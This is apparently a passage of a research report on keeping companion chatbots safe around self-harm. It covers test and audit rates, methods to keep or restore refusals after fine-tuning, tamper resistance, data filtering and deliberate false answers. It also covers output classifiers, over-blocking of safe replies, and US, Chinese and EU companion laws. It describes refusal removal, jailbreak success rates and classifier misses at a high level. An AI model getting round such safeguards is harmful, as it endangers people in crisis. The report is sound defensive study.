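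A harmful-answer rate is unreliable if harm is vaguely defined, however good the judge is. Harm can mean giving practical instructions, encouraging self-harm, writing a suicide note on request or leaving out a crisis number, and the same model can do these at very different rates. A reply with general facts about suicide might be harmful to someone in crisis but useful to a worried parent. The rates of 12.5% and 12.7% for the open-weight models, based on the Center for Countering Digital Hate prompts, count "potentially harmful" content. That category is broader than the usable harmful content that a harmful-answer rate is meant to count, so the figures may overstate how often the models gave practical help.

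Single-turn tests introduce a different error because they give a model one chance to fail, without the persona drift that an emotional conversation can cause. They also remove the context that would show a question is dangerous. A factual question might deserve an answer by itself but not after an hour of messages about wanting to die, and a single-turn test can't measure whether those messages would change the model's answer.

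### From a test rate to a rate in ordinary use

People who design tests choose requests that are likely to reveal failures, whereas most messages to a chatbot have nothing to do with self-harm. The rate in ordinary use depends on what people ask as well as on how the model responds:

rate in use = Σ *w*_*i* × *p*_*i*,

where *w*_*i* is the share of conversations that contain a request of type *i*, and *p*_*i* is the failure rate for that type.

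Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 includes a request for a self-harm method and that the model fails on 12% of these. The rate across all conversations is 0.012%, or 12 in 100,000. Both figures are correct, and a company could truthfully advertise the smaller one, but someone who asks for a method still faces a 12% risk. If half of these requests are indirect and the model fails on 30% of those, the average risk for people who ask rises to 21%. A test made up only of direct requests would miss that increase. (All these figures are invented.)

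Even a low rate of harmful answers can affect many people. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) reports that 1.2 million people discuss suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT in a single week. If one in 10,000 of them received a harmful answer, that would be 120 people a week.

Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December, to measure its performance in ordinary use. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury and flagged 800. The app's own safety classifier had already detected 456 of those. Psychologists reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash's conversational model had still offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80. It offered none in the remaining three, which were all about self-injury without suicidal intent.

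Those three failures are 0.015% of all the conversations sampled, 0.38% of those flagged and 3.75% of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed. Stamatis and colleagues emphasise the 0.38%. For a person at risk, the most relevant figure would be the share of all at-risk conversations that included such a failure, but the exact number of at-risk conversations is unknown because the psychologists didn't review the cases that the classifier had caught.

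Clinicians also reviewed 600 random conversations to check for risks that the automatic search had missed. They found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all of them. By the rule of three, the failure rate across all conversations is probably below 0.5%. But most of the 600 conversations involved people who weren't at risk and didn't need crisis resources. Among the six conversations with signs of risk, zero failures is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

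The audit also counted something different from the tests. A conversation failed if the person received no crisis resources, so one with both a helpline number and a harmful answer would have passed. The test prompts went to Ash's language model alone, whereas the audit covered the complete app, including its classifier and crisis banner. The similarity between the 0.4% of harmful replies in the test and the 0.38% in the audit therefore doesn't show that the test predicted real use accurately.

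The audit's main advantage is that it uses real people's language. One user had invented a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the urge to do it. The safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. A researcher writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of such a code. But the people in the audit had agreed to share their data for research, and may differ from those who hadn't.

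A company that runs an open-weight model in its own app could do such an audit. For copies that people run on their own computers, the only available rates may come from tests.

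## Training methods meant to keep refusal in place

A method meant to keep refusals in place can work well for a developer building a persona and still do nothing to stop someone determined to remove them. The developer wants to preserve the model's refusals and will add a training step or apply a repair to do so. Someone trying to remove them will skip every optional step and can keep trying on a private copy of the model.

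### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

SaRFT, the method for training characters described earlier, limits how far a model's answers may change on risky lines of dialogue. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, limit changes to the model's activations instead. They leave the original weights alone and train small add-on modules that edit the activations as the model runs. Before training, they find the group of directions that controls refusal in the original model, a cone of the kind that Wollschläger and colleagues described. They then penalise any edit that moves activations along those directions:

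loss = *L*_task + λ × average of ‖*P*(new *h* − *h*)‖²,

where *L*_task is the usual loss on the new training data, *h* is an activation before the edit, *P* keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that an activation has two numbers and refusal depends on the first. An edit of (3, 4) costs 3² = 9, while an equally large edit of (0, 5) costs nothing. The model can still learn its new task, provided that it learns mostly in directions that refusal doesn't use.

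Their measurements suggest why training without the penalty weakens refusal. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, each of four refusal directions carried 24% to 26% of the total activation on harmful requests. After training without the penalty, one direction carried 46% and another 14%. Asif and Amiri think this makes refusal more brittle because it depends on fewer directions. With the penalty, the shares stayed between 22% and 30%.

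The tests closest to a developer's situation used harmless training data. The table gives refusal rates on AdvBench and accuracy on the task the model was learning, for both RefusalGuard and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

| Model and training data | Refusal rate, ordinary | Refusal rate, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 58.0% | 95.0% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
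| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 64.0% | 96.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 65.0% | 96.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 63.0% | 95.2% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Keeping the refusals cost between 1.7 and 3.7 points of accuracy, which many developers would accept.

Asif and Amiri also trained five models on a handful of harmful examples, as could happen if a few bad exchanges slipped into a dataset. On three sets of harmful requests, the models refused 21% to 33% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 93% to 99% of the time with RefusalGuard. With RefusalGuard, scores on general tests of ability fell more here, by roughly 5 to 10 points.

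The refusal rates probably overstate how well RefusalGuard works. After the harmful training, the protected Llama refused 99.2% of AdvBench requests, yet a separate score put 21% of its answers in the most harmful category. At least a fifth of its answers must have counted as both refusals and severely harmful. The paper doesn't explain the overlap. The scorer may have made mistakes, or some answers may have opened with a refusal and then helped anyway. With ordinary fine-tuning, 67% of answers fell in the most harmful category, so RefusalGuard reduced harm on both measures, but perhaps by much less than its refusal rate suggests.

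The main comparisons also omit results from before fine-tuning, but a separate experiment includes them for Llama. The model failed to refuse 7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 41% after fine-tuning without a penalty, and 12% with a moderate penalty. A stronger penalty kept the figure at 7%, but performance on useful tasks fell to 74.9%, compared with 78.1% without any penalty.

The training data included no character dialogue. Joad and colleagues found that refusal directions affect both whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal, and a persona is largely a change of wording. Training a character may therefore require some of the changes that RefusalGuard penalises, which would make the persona less convincing or the protection weaker. Asif and Amiri also didn't measure false refusals, so the protected models may have become too cautious.

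### Repairing a model afterwards

A small developer may start with a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, and so cannot protect its refusals during that training. If the original instruct model is still available, the developer can copy its refusal direction into the fine-tuned model without retraining.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* presents one such repair, called SPECTRA. It alters the weights of one layer so that the layer's output becomes

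new *h* = *h* + β*r*,

where *r* is the original model's refusal direction. The size of β depends on the request. It is large when the output resembles what harmful requests produce, and close to zero otherwise. A dangerous request might get a β of 2 and a question about dinner a β of 0.05 (invented figures), so only the first gets a noticeable push towards refusal. The change becomes part of the weights, and anyone who downloads the repaired model gets it too.

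In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama 2, strengthening the original model's refusal direction worked better than strengthening the fine-tuned model's own. One type of jailbreak succeeded 31% of the time before any repair, 25% after a repair with the fine-tuned model's direction, and 4% after a repair with the original's. Fine-tuning had weakened the signal along both directions by about a quarter, and nearly all of the loss came from earlier layers passing on a weaker signal. The original's direction worked better because it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more sharply just as the model was about to reply.

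The full method was tried on five public fine-tunes. The table shows how often each model failed to refuse, first on 100 general harmful requests and then on harmful requests from its own field.

| Model | General requests, before and after | Requests in its field, before and after | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, medicine | 0% → 0% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B, law | 0% → 0% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 points |
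| Llama 2 7B, finance | 0% → 0% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, medicine | 1% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, finance | 21% → 0% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 points |

Before the repair, four of the five models almost never failed on the general requests, but they failed on up to 29% of the harmful requests in their own field. A companion model could likewise pass a standard safety test and fail in the emotional conversations it was trained for. The repair was much less effective against some jailbreaks. One type still succeeded against the law model 43% of the time, down from 66%.

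Most abilities changed by only a point or two. The finance version of Gemma, which gained the most refusals, lost 5 points on a reading test. Results on long conversations were erratic. The score for remembering earlier instructions fell from 29.4% to 13.0% in one model and rose from 10.1% to 23.5% in another. These scores were already low, so the swings may be mostly noise. But a companion chatbot has to keep its persona throughout a conversation, so its developer would need to check whether the training affects this.

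Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, report less favorable results for the same idea. They tested one pre-trained model and fine-tunes that other people had uploaded, including some with deliberately weakened refusals. Their repair is a separate file that a developer calculates once from an instruct model and can attach to any of its fine-tunes. Each row below shows averages for the original instruct model, then its fine-tunes, then the repaired fine-tunes.

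| Original model | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% → 49.1% → 40.7% | 72.6% → 70.0% → 72.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 36.0% → 35.3% → 31.8% | 53.6% → 73.7% → 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4% → 34.0% → 32.8% | 64.9% → 68.7% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 45.0% → 47.3% → 41.7% | 55.4% → 58.9% → 66.5% |

The repaired models answered fewer harmful requests in every family, but still answered about a third or more of them. They also refused more harmless requests, especially the largest model, where false refusals rose by 7.6 points. Fine-tuning alone had already raised false refusals in three of the four families, so it doesn't simply make models more permissive.

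False refusals look far worse here than in SPECTRA's tests, probably because Han and Takahashi used harmless requests that sound dangerous, while SPECTRA's tests used ordinary instructions that hardly any model would refuse. Asking how to support a suicidal friend is a harmless request that sounds dangerous, so Han and Takahashi's test is more relevant to a companion app.

Small differences in their table mean little. Three language models judged about 276,000 answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. With a single judge, some of the improvements in safety became losses. Three of the eight Llama 1B fine-tunes also scored worse overall after the repair, which the averages don't show. For one of them, Han and Takahashi recalculated the direction from a different set of harmless examples. The original direction had raised false refusals by 4.8 points, and the new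 one lowered them by 1.2. For self-harm, the developer would have to choose those examples very carefully.

Neither repair has been tried on a persona, and Zhong and Li's experiment gives reason to doubt that either would work there. Strengthening the signal to refuse hardly helped when a compliant persona blocked it in later layers, so a repair that adds the signal back before those layers could fail in the same way.

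### Training against deliberate removal

Someone who wants a model without refusals can detach a repair file or fine-tune the model again. Tamper-resistant training aims to make refusals, or the absence of a dangerous ability, survive such changes. The developer simulates an attempt at removal during training and rewards the model for still behaving safely afterwards. In simplified form,

loss = *L*_ordinary(θ) + λ × *L*_safe(*A*(θ)),

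where θ stands for the weights and *A*(θ) for the weights after the simulated attempt. The first part keeps the released model useful. The second is low only if the altered model still declines dangerous requests, so training looks for weights from which removal is difficult.

Developers have to guess in advance how someone will try to remove a model's refusals. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reviews several designs. Some spread refusal over many positions in an answer, so that it relies less on the opening words. Others suppress the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to build refusals that don't depend on it. One method, trained against simulated removal, still failed 49% to 68% of the time in its own evaluation when the removal technique varied. Research cited in *Fool's Gold* found that fairly simple further training defeats tamper-resistant defences as a class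 while leaving a model's useful abilities intact.

Tamper resistance has to hold against the most capable person who tries to break it, because copies of an altered model spread easily. A partial defence could still stop a casual user from altering a model themselves.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to filter dangerous text out of the pre-training data so that the model never learns information it would otherwise have to refuse to give.

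In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and others trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the conversation or that a search tool supplied.

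Filtering also does nothing for models that are already public, as Russinovich points out. A small companion developer can't filter the data behind a model it downloads, so only the companies that pre-train models can use this defence.

Whether filtering would suit self-harm is unclear. Knowledge of biological weapons appears mostly in technical writing, but people write about suicide in news reports, novels, medical advice, memoirs and messages to friends. A broad filter would remove much of that, including accounts of how people recovered and how others helped them. A filter that removed only descriptions of methods would lose less, but it would have to separate them from the helpful text around them, and it would miss some.

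A model may also need some of this knowledge to protect people. A chatbot can't help someone keep away from lethal means if it doesn't recognise that something they mention having at home is dangerous. It also needs to be familiar with how people talk about self-harm to recognise indirect warning signs. For example, a model trained on little text about self-harm might not have recognised what the Ash user's private code meant.

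Recognising that something is dangerous takes less detail than explaining how to use it, so filtering the pre-training data might remove that detail and still leave the model able to recognise danger. Researchers could test this by pre-training two models on the same data, with descriptions of methods removed for one of them. They would then compare how often each model gives harmful answers once its refusals are gone, and how well it notices risk in conversations written by clinicians.

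Even a successful filter would solve only part of the problem, because a model can agree that life is hopeless, or encourage someone who already has a plan, without knowing any method. If the person describes the plan, the model has that information in the conversation, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering did not protect against information supplied that way.

### False answers once refusals are gone

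Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, accepts that people will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model untrustworthy. His method, Fool's Gold, also simulates removal during training, and while the refusals are suppressed it teaches the model to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a critical detail wrong. Other parts of the training keep the released model refusing as before and answering harmless questions normally.

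He taught a model to produce a harmless marker phrase, which showed that this kind of switch is possible. When the model learned the phrase during simulated removal, the released model used it in 0.55% of answers and the model without refusals used it in 99.98%. When it learned the phrase in the ordinary way, the released model used it in 78.31% of answers and the model without refusals in 0.14%.

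He then trained eight models from five families to give false answers about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met the targets he had set in advance. After their refusals were removed, 51% to 90% of their answers contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail, which was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in the same models without the defence. But someone who combined many answers to the same request could still reconstruct a correct procedure for 8.3% of the test requests in one model and 62.5% in another.

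The defence works because someone trying to build a weapon has to spend time and money acting on an answer, so a source that is often wrong without any sign of it loses its value. That reasoning doesn't apply to a person in crisis, who may act at once without checking anything.

A false answer about self-harm could also injure someone, because a failed attempt may still leave lasting injuries. Russinovich cautions that a fatal flaw in an answer makes the procedure fail but does not make it safe. When he audited the answers, 6.9% of those from the defended models had the potential to increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the flawed answers from undefended ones. He describes constructing reliably safe false answers as an unsolved problem.

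The false answers may also spread beyond the topics the developer chose. One model trained only on chemical and biological requests gave flawed answers to 84% of other requests for harmful procedures, compared with 21% for the undefended version. A developer who never considered self-harm could therefore release a model that gives false answers about it once someone removes the refusals. The errors also spread somewhat to harmless questions. One model's accuracy on questions about ordinary laboratory procedures fell by 9.8 points after its refusals were removed. If errors like these reached medical questions, they could endanger someone who was already hurt and needed to know what to do.

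False details would do little to stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide. Fool's Gold had no visible effect on harmful requests for persuasion, which involve no procedure to falsify, and neither does telling someone that they would be better off dead. The defence also stays inactive when a prompt gets past the refusals, because the weights haven't changed. When Russinovich used jailbreaks on one defended model, 18.6% of its answers were fatally flawed, close to the original model's 20.0%. The defence would probably stay inactive under a persona set by a system prompt too.

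People using a companion app may not know that its maker started from a model without refusals. Russinovich acknowledges that innocent users of altered models could be given confident falsehoods, and considers it necessary to disclose the method and record each model's origins before deployment. Filtering could accidentally create a milder version of the same danger, because a model trained without certain information may respond with a guess instead of "I don't know." A test of filtering for self-harm would therefore have to check what the model outputs in place of the missing information.

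## Safeguards outside the model and who must provide them

A company that runs a companion app can use filters and other safeguards outside the model, which still work after persona training has removed the refusals in the model's weights. These safeguards protect people only where someone runs them, and who must run them depends on the law.

### One message through a hosted app

Suppose that someone has spent an hour telling an affectionate character how hopeless they feel, and then asks indirectly about ways to die.

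The app can first pass the message to an input classifier, a model that labels text instead of replying to it. This can stop a dangerous request before the chatbot responds. Meta's model card for the open-weight classifier Llama Guard 4 12B lists 14 categories of unsafe content, including suicide and self-harm. But Meta defines the self-harm category as responses that enable, encourage or endorse suicide, self-injury or disordered eating. Someone who writes that they can't go on is doing none of these things, so a classifier that follows the definition closely could let this worrying message through. An app therefore needs to detect distress as well as forbidden content.

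OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers reason about whether a text breaks a policy that the operator writes, so a company could write one covering indirect signs of risk. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the classifiers applied several policies at once, and a text counted as correct only if every label was right. The larger classifier labelled 46.3% of the texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better than one that reasons from a policy.

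If the message gets through, the next safeguard is the chatbot's own refusals. OpenAI's report also has evidence on these. OpenAI advises against using the classifiers as chatbots, but because anyone can, it tested them in that role alongside gpt-oss, the chat models it had fine-tuned them from. The test used difficult multi-turn conversations, and another language model graded the replies. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's self-harm policies.

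| Model | Self-harm intent, before and after fine-tuning | Self-harm instructions, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.0% → 13.6% | 9.0% → 16.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.7% → 16.5% | 10.1% → 14.0% |

Unsafe replies became more common in all four comparisons after the models were trained to label content, a task unrelated to encouraging self-harm. On an older and easier test, the larger model's unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 0.5% to none, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen an improvement. OpenAI describes the declines in safety on the harder test as minor. The report doesn't give the number of conversations behind each figure. Training a model to play a companion might weaken its safety more or less than training it to label content did.

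An output classifier then checks the reply. Meta points out that output filtering lets the chatbot try to answer an unsafe message safely, since the app blocks only unsafe replies. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but caused more refusals. Those refusals can deprive a user of a caring reply, because the chatbot never answers a blocked message.

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 as an output classifier. It flagged 69% of unsafe replies in English and an average of 43% across seven other languages. It also wrongly flagged 11% of safe replies in English and 3% in the other languages. The English figures are averages over 13 categories, and neither Meta nor OpenAI gives a classifier's error rate for self-harm alone, so Llama Guard 4 could be much better or worse at detecting self-harm content than its average. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark of such classifiers,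 found that performance varied widely between categories. It also found that classifiers tended to err by letting harmful text through rather than by blocking safe text, and that they were more reliable on conversations than on single requests.

When harmful replies are rare, even a modest rate of false alarms means that most flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of an app's 100,000 daily replies are harmful. At Meta's average rates for English, the classifier would catch 69 of them and wrongly flag about 11,000 safe ones, so only about one flag in 160 would be correct. Ordinary chat is probably easier to classify than Meta's test set, which would improve the ratio. Still, an app that blocked every flagged reply would interrupt many people who were grieving, writing fiction or asking how to help a friend.

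A second, slower check can remove some false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes how the company handles self-harm in its own products. A small, fast classifier picks out everything that might be relevant, and a larger reasoning model reviews that material. To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs the larger model while the conversation continues. The company can still intervene, but the user may already have read the reply.

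When a check finds a harmful answer, the app has to respond. It can add a crisis number, as Chai did, but that leaves the harmful answer in place. It can replace the answer instead, although a stock apology would still be a poor response to someone in distress.

The app can also alert a trained staff member, who may understand a conversation that a classifier misreads. But staff usually see only the conversations that an earlier check has flagged, and they may respond too late.

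Finally, logging conversations lets the company find out which checks failed and test a fix, though it doesn't prevent harm at the time. The auditors of the mental-health app Ash could find the cases it missed only because they had the conversations. Logging also creates a store of people's most private messages, which employees could read and intruders could steal.

### What gets through two checks

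Suppose that a model gives harmful answers to 5% of self-harm requests and that an output classifier catches 90% of harmful answers. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

harmful answers that reach the user = 0.05 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.005, or 0.5%.

The errors may not be independent. A reply that avoids blunt words could come from a question that did the same, and an unusual question may defeat both the model and the classifier. Imagine that nine requests in ten use plain wording and one uses indirect wording:

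| Wording | Share of requests | Model gives a harmful answer | Classifier misses a harmful answer | Harmful answer reaches the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Indirect | 10% | 32% | 55% | 17.6% |
| Average | | 5% | 10% | 1.85% |

The average error rates are the same as before, but nearly four times as many harmful answers get past the classifier, almost all of them to people who asked indirectly. (All these numbers are invented.) If the classifier missed every harmful answer the model gave, the rate of harmful answers reaching users would be 5%, the same as with no classifier.

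Real classifiers also catch less than 90% of failures on average. Llama Guard 4 has a recall of 69% in English, so if a model failed 5% of the time, its failures would still get through 1.55% of the time, even if the errors were independent. At the classifier's average recall in the other languages, the figure would be 2.85%.

A company has to test the whole app on the same requests and count what reaches the user to find the true figure. Multiplying two published rates usually gives too low a number if the same requests are hard for both parts. The choice of classifier may affect this overlap. Meta made Llama Guard 4 from a pre-trained Llama 4 model, and warns that gaps in the training data may limit the classifier's judgement. A companion built on a related model could plausibly have the same gaps. But one layer can make up for another, as Ash's conversational model did when it correctly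 interpreted the user's private code.

### On the user's own computer

When someone downloads a model and runs it on a laptop, most safeguards outside the model disappear. The model's own refusals remain, if that copy still has them, but no company is there to read the logs, alert staff or notice that the same person has asked five times. The software used to run the model may include a crisis message, but only if its maker added one and the user leaves it on.

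Classifiers can run locally. Llama Guard 4, for example, has 12 billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor. Many companion models are smaller, so the classifier could need more memory than the chatbot it checks. A parent setting up a shared computer, or someone who knows they are in danger on bad nights, might choose to install one, but other users could switch it off when it was most needed.

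Some people may run a chatbot at home because they fear that a company would read their messages or call someone. More intrusive safeguards in hosted apps could lead people with this fear to switch to software that has none. This report has no measurement of how many would switch, but anyone writing a rule that increases monitoring should consider the possibility.

### What the companion laws require

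At least four groups could help prevent this problem. The original developer decides what the pre-trained model learns and whether the instruct model refuses. The fine-tuner can preserve those refusals or lose them, and the host decides which models to distribute. Only the app operator can check a conversation as it happens. The main companion chatbot laws mostly apply to operators.

| Rules | Duty concerning self-harm | Who has the duty | A person running a downloaded model alone |
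|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Maintain a protocol to prevent self-harm content and refer users to crisis services | Operators of companion platforms | Probably not covered |
| New York, companion law | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, with crisis referrals | Anyone who operates or provides a companion for a user | Probably not covered |
| China, measures on human-like services | Avoid content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm; intervene and contact someone in an emergency | Providers of emotional companionship to the public in China | Probably not covered |
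| EU, AI Act duties for general-purpose models | None specific to self-harm | Model developers and a few modifiers | Not covered unless the person becomes a provider |

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). Its central duty, set out in New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), is that a companion must have a protocol for detecting a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and must then refer the user to a crisis service. The text doesn't expressly forbid a companion to describe a method, but it does require reasonable efforts at "addressing" the danger, and a court might well decide that a helpline beneath a harmful answer fails that test.

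California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) goes further and covers what the chatbot produces. To let a companion chatbot engage with users, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and must publish details of it. The law now applies, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

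The wording could lead operators to block too much. They must report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that could include asking someone whether they are thinking about suicide, a question the National Institute of Mental Health advises bystanders to ask. An operator worried about lawsuits could make the chatbot drop the subject and show a phone number, which would be easy to document.

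Neither state requires operators to find out whether the referrals help. California requires operators to report how many referral notifications they sent in the previous year, but a high count could mean many users at risk, a sensitive detector, or many false alarms. The count can't show whether anyone called, whether the phone number worked, or how the person was a week later. The law requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, but not for measuring the effect of referrals. An earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits. According to the California Legislature's analysis, self-reporting replaced the audits, and the bill lost some of its support because of the amendments.

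China's rules require the most direct intervention. *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, by Duball, reports that they took effect on 15 July 2026. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, if a user shows extreme emotion, the service must promptly produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene to help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must ask for such a contact when users register.

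An earlier draft would have required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user expressed an intention to self-harm, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The final text dropped that requirement. Having a stranger replace a trusted character could be jarring, but messaging the user's emergency contact isn't clearly gentler. The message may quickly bring help from someone who knows the user, but it may also reach a relative whose treatment of them is part of the reason for their distress. A false alarm would also reveal private conversations needlessly. The measures require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks, but leave them to work out how to do both.

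Other articles bar providers from training models on sensitive personal information from conversations without separate consent, unless another law allows it, and require them to let users delete their chat histories. Providers also have to keep logs, so a company must work out which records it can delete and which it needs for tracing failures.

### Downloads, fine-tuners and hosts

All three companion laws are written for cases where one party offers a service to another. California defines an operator as someone who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a user as someone who is not the operator. A person running a model for themselves would be the operator and so could not also be a user, which would leave no one for the law to protect. China's measures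 cover services to the public.

The laws apply less clearly to publishing weights for others to download. California's definition of a companion chatbot includes a natural-language interface and the ability to sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. New York's covers only systems that do all three of the following: remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. A file of weights does none of this without other software. Someone who distributed a complete package, with a character, a memory and a chat window, might count as "providing" a companion in New York even if it ran entirely on the user's machine. That is only a reading of the text, and a court could disagree.

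China's measures come closest to regulating the model itself. Providers that pre-train or fine-tune must manage their training data and use techniques such as adversarial training to make the output safer. They must assess a service's safety before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must cover how the service recognises and responds to users in extreme situations. App stores must check that an app has completed its assessment and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. But a site that shares model weights may not count as an app store, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures are unlikely to reach providers outside China.

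The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and regulates general-purpose models as well as the products that contain them. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Someone who modifies such a model takes on a developer's duties only in exceptional cases. European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original:

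modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute.

Persona training falls far short of this threshold. For the same model, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. In a hypothetical case where the original training used 15 trillion tokens and the persona dataset has 10 million, the fine-tuner would have to use more than five trillion tokens to cross the threshold, over 500,000 times the size of the dataset. Editing the weights to remove refusals can take even less computing power. Because the threshold is based on computing power, a modification that makes a model much more dangerous to someone in crisis can fall well below it.

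Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the Commission is concerned with significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes that any modification above the threshold causes one. Removing a model's refusals leaves its knowledge mostly unchanged, so it may not count as a change in capability. Even a fine-tuner who crossed the threshold would usually have to provide only documentation, a summary of the added training data and a copyright policy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Modifying a model with systemic risk brings heavier duties, but that category is for the most powerful models, which few people run on a laptop.

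In the EU, the original developer is responsible for the model, and the company that integrates it into an app is responsible for the finished system, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company can therefore have duties as an operator even if it has none as a fine-tuner.

### Enforcement

New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 for each day of a violation, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. In California, people injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. China's largest fine under the measures is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford that, but the authorities can also order it to stop offering the service.

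States have acted against chatbot companies without waiting for laws on companion chatbots. On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI, alleging that the app preyed on children and led them to self-harm. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first such case by a state. The suit followed a letter in which 42 attorneys general asked more than a dozen technology companies for stronger safeguards. Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* also describes a wave of private lawsuits over deaths, and bills in at least seven other states. These allegations are not findings, and a lawsuit is little evidence of whether safeguards improved afterwards.

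The Kentucky case concerns a company with an app, customers and conversations that it could have checked. A regulator has much less to act on when an anonymous fine-tuner uploads a companion model and never runs it. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's measures leave it unclear whom they regulate, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Such duties could apply to a business that supplies a model for someone else's companion app, but they would do little about a model already on a user's computer.
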